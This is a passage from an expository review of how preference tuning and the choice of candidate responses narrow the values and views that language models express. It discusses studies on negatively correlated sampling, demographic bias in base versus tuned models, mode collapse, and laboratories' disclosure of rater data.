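*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* measured how often four responses, sampled from a model in the usual way, gave raters a real choice of values. Averaged across the models, only 15% of sets contained a response expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably widen the choice.

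Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious rater still has to choose one, perhaps by length or warmth. A rater pool that is 90% religious could therefore produce the same data as one that is 10% religious.

A different aggregation rule wouldn't help either, because it would use the same comparisons, which contain no faith-based answers. Giving religious raters more weight would only amplify their preferences for length and warmth. A separate reward model for religious raters would fail for the same reason.

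With 15% coverage, the data contain some information about traditional responses, but only about 1,500 of 10,000 prompts would yield a set that includes one. The model's starting odds are a second problem. If people liked both kinds of answer equally, a model that rarely gave traditional answers before tuning would still rarely give them afterward.

The team's remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They implemented it by asking a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". This raised coverage to 60% for traditional responses and 53% for survival responses.

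To test the effect on training, the team built three datasets from the opening prompts of PRISM conversations. The first contained independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the second PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. GPT-4o then labeled the response that best expressed a chosen value as preferred. The team tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this data with supervised training and then DPO. The table shows how often the tuned model expressed the value better than the original model did, where 50% means no change.

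| Value that GPT-4o favored | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Using 21 models instead of one helped with traditional and survival values, but much less than changing the sampling method did. The team adapted two Llama models to each of the four values in four ways. Negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31 of the 32 cases (author's count). The exception was steering the smaller model toward survival values by putting examples in its prompt.

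This is good evidence that the choice of candidate responses limits what a model can learn. But GPT-4o supplied all the preferences, and within each dataset it always favored the same value, so there was no disagreement to aggregate. With real raters, better candidates would make a minority's preference visible in the data, but the developer would still have to decide how much influence it gets. The team later collected the Community Alignment dataset with this sampling method, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used the choices recorded in it for their welfare estimates.

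### Biases that predate preference tuning

Base models can help show where the narrow range of candidates came from. A base model has been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. If it already fits some groups better than others, the raters who later judge its responses can't be the original cause of that difference.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a study of 23 open models, compared 11 base models with their tuned versions. The models rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale. A similarity score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the probabilities each model gave to the five ratings matched the ratings given by different demographic groups. The approach follows Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who compared language models' answers with American opinion surveys.

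Every base model matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, so the gap existed before tuning. On average, similarity to White annotators exceeded similarity to Black annotators by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned models. The size of the gap is uncertain, because it shrank when the researchers adjusted for differences in the number of annotators per group. Base models generally matched the oldest annotators best and most tuned models matched the youngest best, so tuning may also have changed which age group the models matched.

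The tuned models' answers were much more concentrated on one or two ratings. On a measure of spread where 1 means all five ratings are equally likely and 0 means one rating has all the probability, base models averaged 0.919 and tuned models 0.274. Some of the base models' spread may come from trouble with the multiple-choice format rather than from accurately representing human disagreement.

Asking a model to answer as a member of a given group didn't reliably correct the lean. It brought base models' ratings closer to the named group's, on average, for every gender, race and education group. But it moved tuned models' ratings 0.033 further from those of Black annotators. On offensiveness, the tuned models exaggerated how much Black annotators' ratings differed from the average.

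Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, make a stronger claim about pretraining. They prompted four small tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families to rate social media posts and comments for harmful content. They then used "ghost predictions", model ratings that no human annotator had given, to build a profile of each model's errors. They compared this profile with those of individual annotators and counted how many members of each demographic group were among the closest quarter of annotators.

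The largest group, 169 men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, was the worst match in 14 of 16 comparisons (author's count). Lai and colleagues argue that recruiting more annotators from a group therefore isn't enough to align models with it. Their experiment can't test that, because they never trained the models on these annotations, so a group's size in the dataset couldn't affect the models. Any mismatch must come from earlier training, so the result is evidence about inherited bias, not rater pools. The men from Sub-Saharan Africa were also not a majority, since the next largest group had 167 people.

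The mismatch is also less certain than the count of 14 out of 16 makes it seem. In 12 of the comparisons, about 22% of these men were in the closest quarter, compared with the 25% expected by chance. With 169 people, that difference is only about one standard error. Those 12 comparisons don't look independent either. The reported shares are multiples of 1/676, and 676 is four times 169, which suggests that each comparison pooled the annotators' profiles from all four models. In the other four comparisons, where the models differed more, the share ranged from 13% to 27%.

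Lai and colleagues suspect that pretraining text underrepresents Sub-Saharan African views of what is offensive. They didn't test base models, so earlier tuning could be responsible instead.

### What tuning adds

Comparisons of base and tuned models suggest that tuning narrows the range of answers even when the base model already leaned toward one of them. *SimBench* (2025) measured how well 13 pairs of base and tuned models reproduced the spread of people's answers to questions. Tuning raised a model's score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered it where they were most divided. Magnifying the majority view would produce this pattern, but so would any process that concentrated a model's answers on one option, whether or not most people chose it.

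The narrowing also appears in tasks that have little to do with contested values. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and found much less variety from tuned models than from their base versions. The gap remained even after asking a tuned model for several diverse stories at once. Negatively correlated sampling relies on a similar request, so it may recover only part of the variety that tuning removed.

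Tuned models still have information about views they seldom express. According to *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), they are better than base models at estimating what share of a population holds each opinion, but base models generate text that better reflects the diversity of those opinions. The paper does not establish which stage of tuning narrows the range of views that models express.

*Value Drifts* (2025) measured models' stances on contested topics after each training stage. The stances settled during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Later tuning on preference data barely changed them, whether with DPO or either of two other methods. If that holds more widely, the people or models that write the example answers may affect a model's stances more than the raters who compare responses.

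The researchers used two common preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people. The candidate responses in both datasets may also have differed too little in stance for any method to learn from the differences, which would fit the Community Alignment results. Preference tuning could still have a large effect with other data, and it could change the length or tone of a model's responses without changing the model's stances.

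### What laboratories disclose about raters and labels

To tell whether raters or aggregation shaped a released model, an outsider would need to know who judged the responses, how the developer combined their judgments, how strongly it tuned the model, and how the model behaved before tuning. Laboratories have published some of this information for individual datasets.

Meta describes in detail how it collected the Community Alignment dataset. A data-labeling company supplied the 3,603 annotators and screened them for some English proficiency, even those who rated responses in other languages. Meta told them to rely on their own opinions and removed more than 350 who failed quality checks. The dataset records each person's choices separately, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. NVIDIA's paper on HelpSteer3-Preference also gives the number of raters, their countries and the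 rule for merging their scores.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that Anthropic's older HH-RLHF dataset contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, 28 of whom made most of the judgments. Only one person judged each prompt, so there were no votes to merge. The public data don't identify who made each choice, so outsiders can't check whether those 28 people differed from the rest.

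These documents describe datasets, but none explains how the commercial models in the 21-model comparison were trained, and very different training histories can produce the same behavior. Suppose 60% of people in a population prefer the short necklace answer, and a released model gives it 95% of the time. Each row below describes a training history that would produce that result (author's calculation).

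| Likely culprit | Raters who prefer the short answer | Labels | k | Short answers before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool composition | 95% | All judgments kept | 1 | 50% |
| Strong tuning | 60% | All judgments kept | 7.3 | 50% |
| Majority-vote labeling with tuning | 60% | Majority of five raters | 3.8 | 50% |
| Starting model | 60% | All judgments kept | 1 | 93% |

An outsider could identify the last case by sampling answers from the model as it was just before preference tuning. A base model wouldn't be enough, because supervised fine-tuning happens between pretraining and preference tuning. To tell the other three cases apart, an outsider would need the individual judgments, or at least the split among raters, as well as the merging rule and the value of k.
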